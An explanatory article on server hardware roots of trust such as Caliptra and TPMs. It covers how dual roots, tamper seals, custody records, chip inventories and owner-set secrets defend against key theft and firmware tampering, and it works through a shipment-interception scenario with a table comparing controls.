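A server can have two roots of trust, such as Caliptra in the processor and a TPM on the motherboard. Having both limits the damage only if the verifier requires a report from each, because otherwise an attacker can choose to break the weaker one.

The second root helps most when the flaw is in one maker's code. An intruder who used the TPM-Fail attack would have the TPM's key but not Caliptra's. The two roots must be independent for this to work, and different brand names don't guarantee that, as flaws in the shared TPM reference code and Infineon's library showed.

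A second chip is much less useful against an attacker who has the server on a bench. A laboratory that can spend a week on the machine can attack both chips, one after the other. The second chip still adds time and another chance for the attack to fail, which matters if the attacker has only one night.

Splitting control between organisations can protect against a government that steals the manufacturer's signing key or forces the company to use it. Caliptra can require both the manufacturer and the owner to sign its firmware, so the government would still need the owner's key to install an altered version.

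### Seals, custody records and inventories

Tamper-evident seals and chassis show that someone opened a machine, unless the attacker can replace them convincingly. NSA staff routinely opened and repackaged shipments. A seal is more useful if the factory photographs it and sends the picture separately, so the recipient can compare the two.

Custody records list who had the server and when, so they can reveal a missing day. But the AMD attack needs only hours. An ordinary overnight stop at a warehouse would be long enough, and the record would look normal.

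An inventory links each chip's identity to a server and a rack. Verifiers that accept only chips in the inventory will reject reports signed with a key taken from a processor the attacker bought. CHIPS Alliance recommends such an inventory for Caliptra because there is no general service for revoking the identities that owners create. However, an attacker who copies the key from a chip in the inventory can still sign reports that pass this check.

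Repairs bring back the risk that an owner-set secret removes. If a processor is sent out with its secret already set, someone can copy the secret in transit, and the chip will have the same identity when it returns. An operator can set a new secret in the second slot before putting the processor back into service, or refuse to take back repaired processors.

Retired chips need similar care. Caliptra's specification describes a command that burns every bit of the fuse secrets to 1, which leaves nothing to read. If a chip is too damaged to run the command, the operator has to shred it. Either way, the operator should also delete the chip's identity from the inventory, in case someone copied the key earlier.

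If an operator only suspects tampering, replacing hardware is often cheaper than an investigation that may find nothing. The replaced hardware has to include the part that holds the key. Replacing the motherboard removes a compromised discrete TPM, but if the technician reuses the old AMD processor, the endorsement key in that processor stays in the server.

### A server intercepted in shipping

Suppose a state diverts a new server for two days on its way to a data centre. The processor contains Caliptra, and the state extracts the factory secret without damaging the chip. It may also alter the server's firmware or leave a small device on the motherboard.

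| Control, in order | Secret copied, nothing else changed | Firmware also altered | Device also left inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and custody records | May detect the opening or the delay | May detect the opening or the delay | May detect the opening or the delay |
| Comparing the board with a reference photograph | Misses | Misses | Probably detects |
| Checking the factory certificate | Misses | Misses | Misses |
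| Checking the firmware's measurements | Misses | Misses if the attacker forges the report | Misses |
| Adding the owner's secret | Makes the copy useless for the new identity | Ends the forgeries | Fails if the device can extract the new secret |
| Checking the measurements again | Nothing to find | Detects | Misses |
| Accepting only listed identities | Rejects reports signed with the copied secret | Rejects forged reports | Misses |

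The factory certificate does not help because the chip is genuine. The first measurement check can also fail to detect altered firmware, which could intercept the request and return a clean report signed with the copied secret.

The owner's secret is the only control that reliably defeats a clean copy, but it works only if technicians do the steps in the right order. They should inspect the board first, because a device like the AMD researchers' microcontroller could attack the chip again after they add the secret. They should then install known firmware and add the secret over a direct connection. Over a network, an attacker could use the copied factory secret to register a false identity in the chip's place. CHIPS Alliance warns about this case and says owners can't rely on the factory identity alone when they register a new identity.

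If a server's chip has no slot for an owner's secret, a careful attacker who only copies the key could pass every check in the table. The operator would then depend on the attacker not knowing which shipment to intercept. Cisco tried to keep attackers from knowing this by shipping equipment to fake addresses.
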